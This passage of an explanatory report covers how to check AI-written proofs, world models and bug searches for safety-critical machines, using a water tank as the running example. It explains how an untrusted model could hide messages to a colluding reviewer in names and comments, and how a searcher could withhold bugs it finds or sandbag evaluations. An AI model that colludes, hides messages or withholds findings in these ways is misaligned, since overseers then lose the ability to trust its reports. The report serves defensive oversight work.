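ARIA's programme has so far produced mostly theory and early tools for world models. The theory teams are designing a common language for models that mix software, continuous physics, chance and neural networks. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of this work as finished and some as still active, including a University of York framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical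 models of their processes. As of early December 2026, neither the programme's thesis nor its main page gives measured results on how accurate AI-written models of physical systems are.

The measured results therefore come from the two studies of AI-written simulations and from *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026). That paper used AI to prove safety properties of systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion, as cars and trains do. It succeeded in all five case studies and also derived a controller in four, all beyond the reach of earlier automatic methods. This is impressive progress in proving properties of a model, but it doesn't check whether the model is true.

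### Missing physics and human behaviour

Some critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model, because the world is too complex and sometimes chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy makes assumptions, and that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is fair, but a guarantee can weaken until it is useless, as in the example of the tank with an inflow limit of 25.

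They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well. This argument is less convincing. Such an AI could correct its plan as it went along, and it would need only one plan that worked, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody could audit.

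A related objection is that a world model good enough to check a very capable AI would have to be about as capable as that AI. The best reply is that a model can leave out whatever the specification doesn't depend on. The tank's model needs only an upper limit on inflow, which turbulence doesn't affect, so it doesn't have to predict how the water swirls or what the level will be on a given day. It is still unclear how far this applies beyond tanks.

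The agents identified missing physics only when the data showed it. The descriptions of the spring and the sled left out damping and friction, and every successful agent worked out from the data that something was slowing the device down. In the drive train, however, agents settled on the wrong kind of friction because the measurements didn't rule it out.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest listing everything that people might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving safety in every case. For example, if an operator might add a hose that carries 5 litres a minute, the tank in the proof has to allow for 7 litres a minute, which requires 280 litres of headroom. If the operator might also jam the valve open, no amount of headroom is enough. The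 owner then has to assume that nobody will jam it, or fit a lock and assume that the lock holds.

This method also requires someone to decide what belongs on the list. Djaffal and colleagues tested AI models on situations that depend on social norms. In one, a robot is arranging the seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company has asked for men and women to sit together, but a venue employee privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them. Two AI models turned the same description into differently structured world models. Across 14 such situations, naming the country changed the structure that most of the AI models produced. The study had no agreed correct version to compare them with, and human annotators had not yet done the planned review.

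## Limiting what proof text can carry between models

Naming a country changed the world models that most of those AI systems wrote, and the names in a proof can also affect how an AI reviews it. This matters most when one untrusted model writes a proof and another reviews it. The writing model names variables and lemmas, adds comments, and chooses one valid series of steps out of many. The reviewer reads all of this, although a kernel ignores nearly all of it. If the two models were working together, perhaps because they are copies of one model, the writing model could use these choices to pass the reviewer a message that the owner doesn't notice, such as which flawed statement to approve. Experiments have shown that language models can sometimes pass simple hidden messages in ordinary-looking text.

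The owner can remove most of the free choices from the proof text before the reviewer sees it, without needing to know whether it contains a hidden message. Searching for hidden messages is a weak defence, because finding none is little evidence that there are none.

### The upper limit

Suppose the author makes $n$ free choices among $k$ options each. It can then produce $k^n$ different texts, and picking one of them conveys at most

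$$\log_2 k^n = n \log_2 k \ \text{ bits.}$$

A name chosen from 16 options can carry 4 bits, so a proof with 200 such names can carry up to 800 bits, the same as 100 characters of text stored at 8 bits each. Comments can carry far more for their size. A single 100-character comment can carry up to about 657 bits if each character can be any of the 95 on a standard US keyboard.

These figures are upper limits. An honest author who names 200 things has the same 800 bits available as a dishonest one, so the figure is not evidence that anyone sent a message. An author could use all 800 bits only if the reviewer knew in advance what every combination of names meant and the author used whatever names the message required, however odd.

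The ceiling covers only the choices that somebody has counted. If 20 lemmas could appear in any order, their order can carry up to $\log_2 20! \approx 61$ more bits. The limits also add up across files. A reviewer that reads 1,000 such proofs in one session could receive 800,000 bits from the names, while a fresh session for each proof keeps the limit at 800 bits per session.

Lowering the limit on how much information proof text can carry rules out long messages, such as a detailed plan, but not short ones like "approve this", which takes only one bit. For a dangerous machine, the owner should therefore try to show the reviewer nothing that the untrusted model chose freely.

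### Why the kernel's verdict is unaffected

Comments never reach the kernel. The names of variables inside a formula do, but *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, explains that they are used only for printing. The kernel identifies these variables by position, so it treats "for every reading r" and "for every reading x" as the same formula. It uses the names of theorems and definitions to look them up, but a program can still rename one everywhere it occurs without affecting the verdict, as long as it leaves built-in names such as `Nat` alone.

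Lean has a rule called proof irrelevance, so the choice of proof steps makes no difference to later results. The Lean Language Reference's *Propositions* states that any two proofs of the same proposition are "completely interchangeable", and Lean treats them as equal by definition. Suppose a tank's controller accepts a new alarm level only with a proof that the level is safe. A ten-line proof and a ten-thousand-line proof produce the same controller, because Lean removes proofs when it compiles a program.

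For proof irrelevance to be consistent, Lean has to stop programs from computing different data from different proofs of the same proposition. If a function could return 0 for one proof $p$ and 1 for another proof $q$, then $p = q$ would give $0 = 1$, and anything could be proved from that. The Lean Kernel Arena tests kernels on an invalid proof that relies on this mistake, which Anthony Wang found with the help of Aristotle. The arena's page *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental kernel that saves time by using proof irrelevance to skip a comparison that other kernels make when comparing expressions that contain proofs. The kernel still has to check each proof, and it rejected all 49 invalid proofs in its test set.

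Under proof irrelevance, a kernel still accepts only valid proofs, but once a proof has passed, nothing depends on which valid proof it was. A message to a reviewer can't change whether a sound kernel accepts the proof.

### Why a reviewer's judgement may change

Text that has no effect on a program can still sway a reviewer, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on the same correct and incorrect programs with and without such text. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on incorrect Java programs from 84.8% to 65.5%. Comments describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs by 26.7 percentage points. Those models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but an owner shouldn't assume the problem has gone away.

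People also have trouble recognizing incorrect specifications. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function does. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of the result, much like a small specification. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

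Comments explaining the assertions gave no overall benefit. Poor comments led to lower accuracy than good ones and made the programmers more confident than no comments did. This suggests that reviewers lose little without the author's comments. But the programmers could always read the function's documentation, so reviewers should still see the owner's original request.

### Five preventive steps

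| Step | What it removes | What remains | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove comments | The author's free text | Names, order and proof steps | Some explanations were useful |
| Rename by a fixed rule | The choice of names | The structure of the formulas | "inflow" may become "v3" |
| Print the statement from the exported proof object | Comments, layout and custom notation | Names, and the choice of definitions | Formulas are longer and look unfamiliar |
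| Withhold the proof from statement reviewers | Every choice made only in the proof | Choices in the statement and its definitions | No clues from the proof, such as a suspiciously short one |
| Have a trusted model rewrite what others must read | Most of the author's wording | The content, and anything the trusted model copies | The rewrite may contain mistakes |

It is best to start by withholding the proof from the reviewer, because the kernel has already checked it. If 180 of the 200 names occur only in the proof, this reduces the limit for names from 800 bits to 80. A program can still tell the reviewer whether the proof is "short", "medium", "long" or "very long", a message that carries at most two bits.

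The owner should fix a rule for renaming in advance, and an ordinary program should apply it, for example by numbering names in order of first appearance. Two statements that differ only in their names then come out identical, so the names carry no information. The same program can put independent definitions into a standard order. Words that the owner defined, such as "level", can keep their names, since the untrusted model didn't choose them.

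Neutral names make code harder for AI models to understand, but much less so than misleading names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a description matched a piece of code. GPT-4o-mini was right 88.3% of the time with the original names, 79.7% with neutral placeholders and 67.9% with names taken from an unrelated program.

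With placeholders, GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy only by rejecting correct descriptions, which for an owner would mean more false alarms. However, the wrong descriptions were random and easy to reject, and a subtly wrong specification might be harder to catch without good names. In a separate test, where the models could work out the answer from nearby code, placeholders made no significant difference.

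The placeholders should also be short. Moon and colleagues found that replacing names with random letters tended to make AI judges more lenient towards wrong programs, especially when the new names were long.

An owner with the resources for two reviews can give one reviewer the version with the original names and another the version with placeholders, and let either raise an alarm. A misleading name might fool the first reviewer, but it can't stop the second from raising an alarm. Using two reviewers this way also produces more false alarms.

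**Printing from the exported proof object** prevents the author from controlling how the statement looks. *Extra*, the Lean community's tutorial chapter on printing, explains that Lean doesn't keep the text from which it built a formula, so every printout is a reconstruction. Users can extend Lean's standard printer with their own code, which is a reason to use a printer outside Lean when the author is untrusted. According to the Lean Language Reference, some external checkers can print formulas in a raw form that notation changes don't affect.

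The raw form is hard to read because it lacks familiar notation. *Future work and open issues* points out that a printer could reproduce custom notation only by including the machinery behind it, which would add to the trusted base. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes two problems that remain with raw printing. Lookalike characters can disguise a changed definition, and an author can alter a definition so far down that no reviewer looks at it. Renaming deals with the first if the placeholders use only plain letters and digits, and Comparator deals with the second if the owner has a trusted challenge file. If the owner wrote that file by hand, reviewers can read it instead of the raw form, and the untrusted model then has no control over what they see.

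**Rewriting by a trusted model** is mainly for text that a fixed rule can't normalise, such as an argument that a world model fits a particular site. The trusted model should write a fresh version from the content rather than edit the original line by line. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a small case study, found that wrong names persisted when a model translated code but mostly disappeared when it wrote a new implementation.

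A rewrite can change the meaning, so someone has to compare it with the original. For formal statements, a program can do part of this. Proving that the old and new statements imply each other isn't enough, because any two proved theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones like "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational".

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts how one statement may turn into the other. It allows logical rearrangement, rewriting with equations and equivalences from the library, changes of variables, and simple weakening such as dropping one of two claims. A chain of these steps must exist in each direction. For example, "x + y = z" can become "y + x = z", but a proof that 5 is prime can't start from the square root of 2.

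When Li and colleagues asked a language model only for proofs that Lean would accept, it proved both directions for about two in five of the pairs of statements that weren't equivalent. Their audit program, which inspects the finished proofs, accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. It accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs when the model was given the best instructions. At that rate, a person would have to compare the versions for about one sound rewrite in five. The check also misses mistakes in the original statement, because a faithful rewrite preserves them. A rewritten prose argument has no comparable check, so the owner has to rely on the trusted model or read both versions.

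### Different reviewers and planted defects

These steps leave some of the author's choices in place, so the choice of reviewer also matters. A copy of the author is the worst reviewer, because it is likely to interpret an unusual choice in the same way. A model from another family is less likely to share a private convention with the author. Another reason to prefer a different family is that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports.

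Using a reviewer from a different model family doesn't make it independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that errors remained correlated across families. Changing families also doesn't protect against simple persuasion. In Moon and colleagues' tests, the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all more lenient towards wrong programs.

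Whichever reviewer the owner picks should share no memory with the author and have no direct contact with it. The owner should also limit feedback to the author. If the reviewer must choose one of eight standard reasons for rejecting a statement, each rejection carries at most three bits of information. The author then gets less help with repairing the statement, so it will probably need more attempts.

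The owner can test whether the author's wording affects the reviewer by planting a known flaw in a statement after the author has finished. The reviewer then judges the flawed statement in the author's wording and in the normalised version, each in a fresh session. If the reviewer repeatedly catches such flaws only in the normalised version, the author's wording is influencing it. The test can't distinguish a hidden message from ordinary persuasion, but the remedy is the same for both.

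A good result is harder to interpret, because planted flaws are better at revealing a careless reviewer than a dishonest one. The owner chose the planted flaws, so they lack any signal that an author might attach to a flaw of its own. A reviewer cooperating with the author could object to every planted flaw and still approve the one the author wanted approved.

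## Judging a report that no bug or counterexample was found

The owner can check a reported bug, but has nothing to check when a reviewer approves every statement or a search finds no bugs. If an untrusted model reports that the first tank can overflow from a reading of 989 litres when the alarm level is 990, the owner can do the sum without trusting the model. The owner should also confirm that the example meets the claim's conditions. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a counterexample. An inflow of 50 litres per second would flood the tank, but it isn't a counterexample because the claim covers only inflows up to 2 litres per second.

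A model may report finding no bug because there is none, because its search was too weak, or because it found one and did not report it.

### Certificates, complete searches and estimates

The owner's best option is to demand a certificate that no counterexample exists. For the tank, this is the safety proof, and for a solver query, it is a certificate of unsatisfiability. With such a certificate, it doesn't matter how hard the untrusted model searched.

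If nobody can produce a certificate, the next best thing is a complete search within a stated limit. Suppose the owner considers only whole-litre starting levels from 0 to 1,000, inflows of 0, 1 or 2 litres per second that change only at readings, and a period of one minute, which contains six 10-second intervals. The number of cases is

$$1{,}001 \times 3^6 = 729{,}729,$$

and a laptop can run them all quickly. The owner should run them personally, because an untrusted model's report that it tried every case is just another claim. The limit also leaves a lot out, including a starting level of 989.5 litres and any overflow that takes longer than a minute to develop. Extending the search to ten minutes would raise the number of cases to about $4 \times 10^{31}$, which no computer could finish.

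The weakest option is to estimate how much the search misses, but it is often the only one available, for example when a model looks for mistakes in a specification and nobody can list all the possible mistakes.

It also helps to ask a question that allows more than one useful answer. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the checking in two earlier benchmarks of open mathematical problems as "one-sided". In those benchmarks, a solution is an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that a program can check. If no such object exists, the task is impossible, and the makers of one benchmark estimate that this is true of 10% to 40% of its problems. FrontierMath Erdős instead accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and an attempt that produces neither leaves the problem unresolved. An owner can likewise record each search as "proved safe", "counterexample" or "unresolved",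 and count a report of "no bug found" as "unresolved".

### Recall from planted bugs

To estimate what a search misses, the owner can plant known bugs and count how many the searcher reports. If it reports 45 of 50, its measured recall is 90%. Suppose it also reports 27 bugs that nobody planted. If its recall is the same for those, the program contained about 27/0.9 = 30 of them, and the search missed about three.

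The same figure gives some meaning to silence. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that a controller contains one bug. A searcher with 90% recall finds none. The chance that there is a bug after all is now

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%.$$

This assumes that the searcher reports whatever it finds. If it withholds half of the real bugs it finds, it fails to report a real bug 55% of the time, and the chance of a bug after a report of none is about 12%. If it withholds all of them, the chance is still 20%, so the owner learns nothing from the search. Measured recall could be 90% in all three cases, because a model that can tell planted bugs from real ones can report the planted bugs and withhold real ones.

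Even with an honest searcher, the estimate fails if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones. For example, in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fully automatic systems searched 54 million lines of code for bugs. Together they found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and 18 real ones, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. (DARPA gives 86% for the planted ones on its results page.) If the systems found 77% of the real vulnerabilities too, the code contained about 18/0.77 ≈ 23, and only about five remained. That is very hard to believe of so much code, when Mozilla has credited a single AI model with finding 271 vulnerabilities in one release of Firefox.

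The number of bugs planted in each file also affects the result. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) planted one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities in each file and asked models to list every type present. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B's recall was 94% with one vulnerability per file and 46% with nine. The models tended to stop after naming three or four. In Python, the same model's recall was slightly higher on the crowded files, at 59% compared with 51%, so there isn't a simple correction. These are old models, but an owner who plants 50 bugs in six files could still measure a very different recall from one who spreads them over 50 files.

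Recall also differs between types of bug. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with Snyk's own security scanner. Claude reported all of the scanner's SQL injection findings, half of its path traversal findings and none of its cross-site request forgery findings. The scanner can be wrong, so these results measure agreement rather than true recall. Still, an owner who planted only SQL injection bugs would have greatly overestimated Claude's agreement with the scanner on the other two types.

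### The overlap estimate

With two searchers, the owner can make an estimate without planting anything. Suppose the first finds 30 bugs, the second finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The first searcher found 18 of the second's 24 bugs, or 75%. If that is also its recall on all the bugs, its 30 finds are 75% of the total, so the total is 40. In symbols, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ bugs found and $m$ shared,

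$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40.$$

Together the searchers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different bugs, which leaves an estimated four unseen. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, tagging the animals they catch and counting how many tagged ones appear in a second catch. The method assumes that the two samples are independent and that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught (*Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018).

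Engineers have applied the method to software inspections since 1992. The first study covered 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects, so it couldn't show whether the estimates were right. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors, so an estimate based on two is rough at best.

Someone has to confirm the reported bugs before counting them. Suppose the second searcher adds six false alarms to its 24 real bugs. The formula then gives a total of 30 × 30/18 = 50, and the estimated number of unseen bugs doubles from four to eight. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused"* (2026) derives the general rule for the simple case where one list is complete and correct. If only 80% of the other list is right, the estimated total is too high by a factor of 1/0.8.

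False alarms at least make the owner more cautious, but withheld bugs and shared blind spots can make the owner less cautious. In the next table, the program contains 40 bugs in every row except the last, where it contains 60.

| What happens | First searcher reports | Second searcher reports | Shared | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report everything they find | 30 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 4 |
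| The first withholds 6 bugs that only it found | 24 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| The first withholds 6 bugs that the second reports | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Both withhold the same 6 bugs | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| There are 20 more bugs that neither can find | 30 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 24 |

The first and last rows contain identical reports, so no calculation on the reports could tell the two situations apart.

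Shared blind spots are common in practice. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues tested six AI systems on 132 known flaws in the rules that programs apply to their users. One flaw let users create access tokens for an administrator, though they were allowed to create them only for their own account. With access to the source code, each system found between 7% and 27% of the flaws. All six missed the same 74 flaws, compared with about 39 expected if their misses had been independent.

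They also tend to find the same bugs. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI agents could attack phone apps. The agents found 14, 13, 10, 9 and 6 of 19 vulnerabilities. If their searches had been independent, all five would have found the same vulnerability less than once on average, but this happened four times. When some bugs are easy for every model and others are hard for every model, the models' findings overlap more than independent searches would, so an estimate of the total number of bugs based on that overlap is too low.

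A count of unseen bugs may also be the wrong thing to estimate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) argues that what matters to users is how likely they are to run into an undiscovered defect, and that no one can calculate this probability from a count without knowing how people use the software. For the 1,000 tanks, four unseen bugs could cause only minor leaks, or one of them could flood a town.

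### How much AI searches find, and what changes the result

AI systems are now good at finding some kinds of bug. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that found 36 of 40 vulnerabilities from the final of a DARPA contest. The contest's winner had found 29 of them, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, found 26. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports weaker results in ordinary use, where two general-purpose agents found an average of about 60% of known flaws in C and C++ programs, and only about a third of their reports were correct. The agents missed some flaws because they never examined the relevant parts of the code.

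They did much worse on the flaws that Yang and colleagues collected. The best of the six systems, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. Attempts failed most often because the system didn't work out the rule that the program was supposed to enforce. Finding what a specification leaves out poses the same difficulty, so a report of no flaws in a specification probably deserves less weight than a report of no memory errors.

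In mathematics, a weaker model's failure to find a counterexample can be badly misleading. GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures in all six of its attempts, while four other models each made one attempt and found nothing. It disproved another in only two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384. Adamczewski and Bloom made 172 attempts on 56 further conjectures, and all of them failed. Some of those conjectures may well be false, but nobody can tell which from the failures.

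Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, measured how often a second or third search changes the answer. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 conjectures chosen at random from recent mathematics papers, and it proposed 49 counterexamples and 33 proofs. Stronger models then read the earlier attempts, tried the remaining 118 conjectures, and proposed counterexamples to 21 of them (18%). Only AI reviewers checked these candidates, and some exploited careless wording. One, for example, was the trivial group (a group with one element). The later searches cost a median of about $0.41 and $1.71 per conjecture, so there is little excuse for stopping after one search of a dangerous machine.

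Training may explain part of the weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Disprove* that AI research in mathematics has concentrated on proofs and often neglected counterexamples. To create practice problems, they take a theorem, remove one of its assumptions and ask the model for a counterexample with a proof that Lean can check. An owner could test a searcher the same way. For example, without the assumption that the controller reads the level every 10 seconds, the tank can overflow, and a competent searcher should find a case where it does.

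**Effort and tools.** *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could construct an input that makes a program take a particular branch, which is one part of finding a bug. When GLM-5.1 could see how close each input came, its success rate rose from 25% at low reasoning effort to 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without that feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%. The software that runs the model had a larger effect. Kimi K2.6 succeeded on 35% of tasks in Claude Code, 17% in its developer's own agent and 4% in a third agent.

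The prompt can change how many flaws a model finds. Yang and colleagues had removed program names from their tests. When they restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%, partly because the models remembered information about those programs. The success rate on famous software may therefore be a poor guide to the success rate on a new tank controller. Prompts can also misdirect a search. Jenne and colleagues asked the first model for precise citations and let it search the web, and it seemed to spend its effort reading about the conjectures instead of attacking them.

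Extra time and money helped little. Yang and colleagues retried ten flaws that all six systems had missed, raising the limits from 20 minutes and $5 to an hour and $50 and adding two newer models. Only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those stayed within the old limits. The company's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so those failures are not evidence about its ability. An owner should record a blocked or refused search as no search.

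**Repetition.** Snyk (2026) ran each scan five times with the same code and prompt. Of the 161 findings that Claude reported and Snyk's own scanner didn't, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs and 22 in all five. Some were probably false alarms, which is a reason to try to reproduce each reported bug. But a single run will usually miss a real bug that appears in only one run out of five.

### Incentives, fuzzing and rediscovery

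The owner can discourage poor effort by rewarding the searcher for the bugs it finds. Teams in DARPA's contest scored points for finding vulnerabilities, proving that they existed and fixing them, with extra credit for speed and accuracy (Trail of Bits, 2025). A team gained nothing by keeping a bug to itself. An AI developer can reward a model in training for each confirmed bug, and an owner can give future work to the models that find the most. Rewarding only confirmed bugs avoids encouraging false alarms. But the incentive works only if the model would choose the reward over leaving the bug in place, and a saboteur might give up the reward to keep the tank above the town unsafe.

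Independent fuzzing sets a minimum standard for a model's bug search. A fuzzer has no motives, so if it finds a crash within an hour that a strong model missed after a day, the owner has good reason to distrust the model's search. Doing better than a fuzzer is much weaker evidence in the model's favor, because fuzzers miss a lot. Shi and colleagues mention a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that went unnoticed for 16 years until an AI agent found it, although fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times. They also had five models pick up where 72 hours of fuzzing had left off in 11 programs. The models found 13 different bugs, though one model found none.

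When a model reports no bug, someone else may later find one that it failed to report. Such discoveries seem to be coming sooner. In April, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau as saying that the Linux kernel's security list was receiving duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before. By May, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation warned that bugs found with AI tended to reach several researchers at once, often on the same day. A model that withheld a Linux bug might therefore be caught quickly. But fewer people will examine the controller for one particular tank, and if they all use the same model, it may withhold the same bug from all of them.

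The owner needs a record of the original search, including the exact code, model, prompt, tools and budget, to learn anything from a rediscovery. Suppose the original search reported five bugs and other people later found five more. The owner runs the same model again on copies of the original code, and it catches such bugs 90% of the time. If the model catches or misses each bug independently, a search with that catch rate would miss five or more of the ten bugs only about once in 600 tries.

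Even that doesn't prove that the model withheld anything. The new runs may have had a smaller piece of code to search or a helpful hint in the prompt. The owner also investigated because of the misses, so this search is more likely than a typical one to have been unlucky. Kimi K2.6's results show how much an honest model's performance can depend on its tools.

The underlying problem is that the owner sees only one number where two are needed. If the searcher is able to find a bug with probability $r$ and withholds what it finds with probability $w$, then

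$$\Pr[\text{it reports the bug}] = r(1-w).$$

A model that finds 90% of bugs ($r = 0.9$) but withholds half of them reports 45% of bugs, the same share as an honest model with $r = 0.45$. Better tools, more effort and further training can reveal ability that earlier tests missed. If they reveal no further ability, the model may have none or may still be holding back. OpenAI reports that, in adversarial tests, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

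If a model reports only 45% of the bugs that eventually come to light, the owner should bring in other searchers, whether the model is weak or dishonest. For the tank above the town, the safest assumption is that $w$ could be 1 for the one bug that matters. Under that assumption, the model's report that it found no bug shouldn't count as evidence that the tank is safe.

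## Testing the pipeline with planted defects

An owner who can't accept an untrusted model's claim that there are no bugs has to rely on the checks, which may have gaps. Planted defects can reveal these gaps, just as they can measure how much a bug search misses. Here the owner uses them to test the whole pipeline from the model's output to final acceptance, including the kernel, the certificate checkers, the frozen specification, the test suites and the ordinary programs that connect them.

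### The procedure

The owner first lists every way in which a false claim could end up accepted, and then builds at least one example of each. For the claim that a tank never overflows, the list might start like this:

| How a false claim could get through | Planted example | How the owner knows it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts a bad proof | A proof for an alarm level of 990 litres | A simulation starts at 989 litres and reaches 1,009 |
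| Someone changes the specification after review | A limit of 10,000 litres in place of 1,000 | A copy on another machine still has the reviewed text |
| The proof uses an assumption that nobody listed | An axiom that the outlet is always open | The proof fails without the axiom |
| A test cannot fail | A test that runs the controller but compares nothing | The test also passes for a controller that floods the tank |
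| The program reports the wrong verdict | The message "accepted" for a bad proof | An independent checker rejects the same proof |
| The world model is wrong | An inflow limit of 1 litre per second | The flow meter shows 2 |

The evidence in the last column has to come from outside the component under test, because a faulty component could confirm its own mistake. *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) does this for a program that checks certificates about how many solutions a logical formula has. Fichte and Szeider wrote 24 bad certificates by hand, at least one for each of the 11 conditions the program tests, and 22 valid certificates for unusual cases such as a formula with no variables. The program gave the right verdict on all 46. They then generated 12.1 million more certificates from small formulas, each either unaltered or with a single change, and counted the formulas' solutions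 by trying every combination of values. The program accepted about 1.55 million of these certificates, all with the correct count.

The hand-built examples were still necessary. For three of the 11 conditions, the 12.1 million generated certificates didn't lead to a single rejection.

The owner then runs each example through the real checks, using the same settings as for genuine work but on a separate copy, so that no planted defect ends up in a working tank. If a defect gets through, the owner repairs the gap, keeps the old example as a permanent test and writes new ones for the same component, because a repair can easily stop only the example that prompted it.

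### Philipp's trial

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp tested the system in which AI agents had built verified certificate checkers. The trial used 61 planted defects in six classes:

| Class of defect | Planted | Got through before repairs | Component responsible for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate for a formula that has a solution | 5 | 0 | Verified checker |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | File protection |
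| Hidden assumption in a proof | 4 | 2 | Tool that compares the code with the trust manifest |
| Test that cannot fail | 7 | 7 | None at first |
| Wrong message from the code that prints verdicts | 3 | 3 | Manifest tool |
| Mismatch between a claim and the solver's query | 39 | 0 | Translation validator |
| **Total** | **61** | **14** | |

After the repairs, Philipp reran the same list and nothing got through.

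Tests outside the checks confirmed that the defects were real. An independent solver found a solution to each formula that had a false certificate. Verus accepted a false claim with each of the two hidden assumptions that the checks missed, and rejected the claim without the assumption.

Overall, 14 of the 61 planted defects (23%) got through, but this figure makes the original system look better than it was. Most of the defects belong to the last class, and 36 of those 39 came from the translation validator's own test suite, so it isn't surprising that the validator stopped them. In the four classes that depended on ordinary, unverified tools, 14 of 17 defects got through.

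The verified checkers' soundness theorems cover every possible certificate, so the five false certificates mainly confirm that the theorems describe the program that actually runs. Without the theorems, five would be a very small sample. The five included kinds of false proof that two established, unverified checkers accept.

Philipp counts six gaps, all in the tools and rules around the checkers:

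- The file protection for frozen specifications covered only some of the ways to change a file.
- The manifest tool had two gaps, because in both cases it missed code that the compiler would read.
- Nothing looked for tests that cannot fail.
- The translation validator was sound, but no rule required anyone to run it, and it had not yet covered one of the three fast checkers.
- The manifest listed the functions that print verdicts but did not fix what those functions contained.

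An agent found the gap in the validator's use by looking up every place it ran. The planted defects revealed the other five gaps.

Philipp considers the last gap the most significant, and freezing the printing code was meant to fix it. Other repairs turned customs into requirements. For example, changing a checker in the main version of the code now requires a report showing that the validator passed every query for that exact version.

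The tools that measure the results need testing too. In two early readings, the system had correctly reported failure for a rejected certificate, but a mistake in how the trial read the result made it look as if the system had reported success.

### What the altered programs revealed

Philipp's agents also ran a mutation test, which makes small changes to working code to see whether the checks detect them. They made 500 altered versions of verified code from the three fast checkers and 14 example programs. Eight didn't compile, and verification rejected 396 of the other 492, or 80.5%.

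It would be wrong to conclude that a fifth of all faults get past the proofs. An AI agent sorted the 96 survivors into groups:

| What the change affected | Survivors | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The checker rejected more than before | 32 | The specification demands only soundness |
| Code that reads certificates | 25 | Little, because later steps check what this code produces |
| Example functions with a weak specification or none | 19 | The examples specify too little |
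| Nothing that affects the result | 10 | No defect |
| Code that reports the verdict | 5 | A serious gap |
| Starting values that the specification leaves open | 5 | Several starting values are allowed |

Only the five changes to the reporting code could directly have turned a rejection into an apparent acceptance. Philipp's agents wrote six more changes of that kind by hand, and all six passed verification. They therefore extended the proof to cover the program's exits, and verification then rejected all 23 changes they tried there. The grouping is less certain than the counts, because the agent relied on reading the code to argue that the ten changes said to have no effect had none, and tests confirmed this for only the six they covered.

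The unverified code did much worse. One parser, which reads queries about fixed-width machine numbers, had no proof and no second version to compare it with. A reviewer made 18 targeted changes to it, and 15 passed the agents' existing tests. Three of those could have led the system to accept a false claim. The agents added 101 tests, which now catch all 18. These changes were chosen to be hard to catch, so the comparison with 80.5% isn't quite fair. Still, the result suggests that owners should plant most of their defects in code that has no proof.

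A person needs to examine the altered versions that survive. Amaral and Mendes (2025) automated the alterations for Dafny in *MutDafny*, using 40 kinds of change and a collection of 794 real programs. They examined some of the surviving versions by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

### A sound checker that rejects valid proofs

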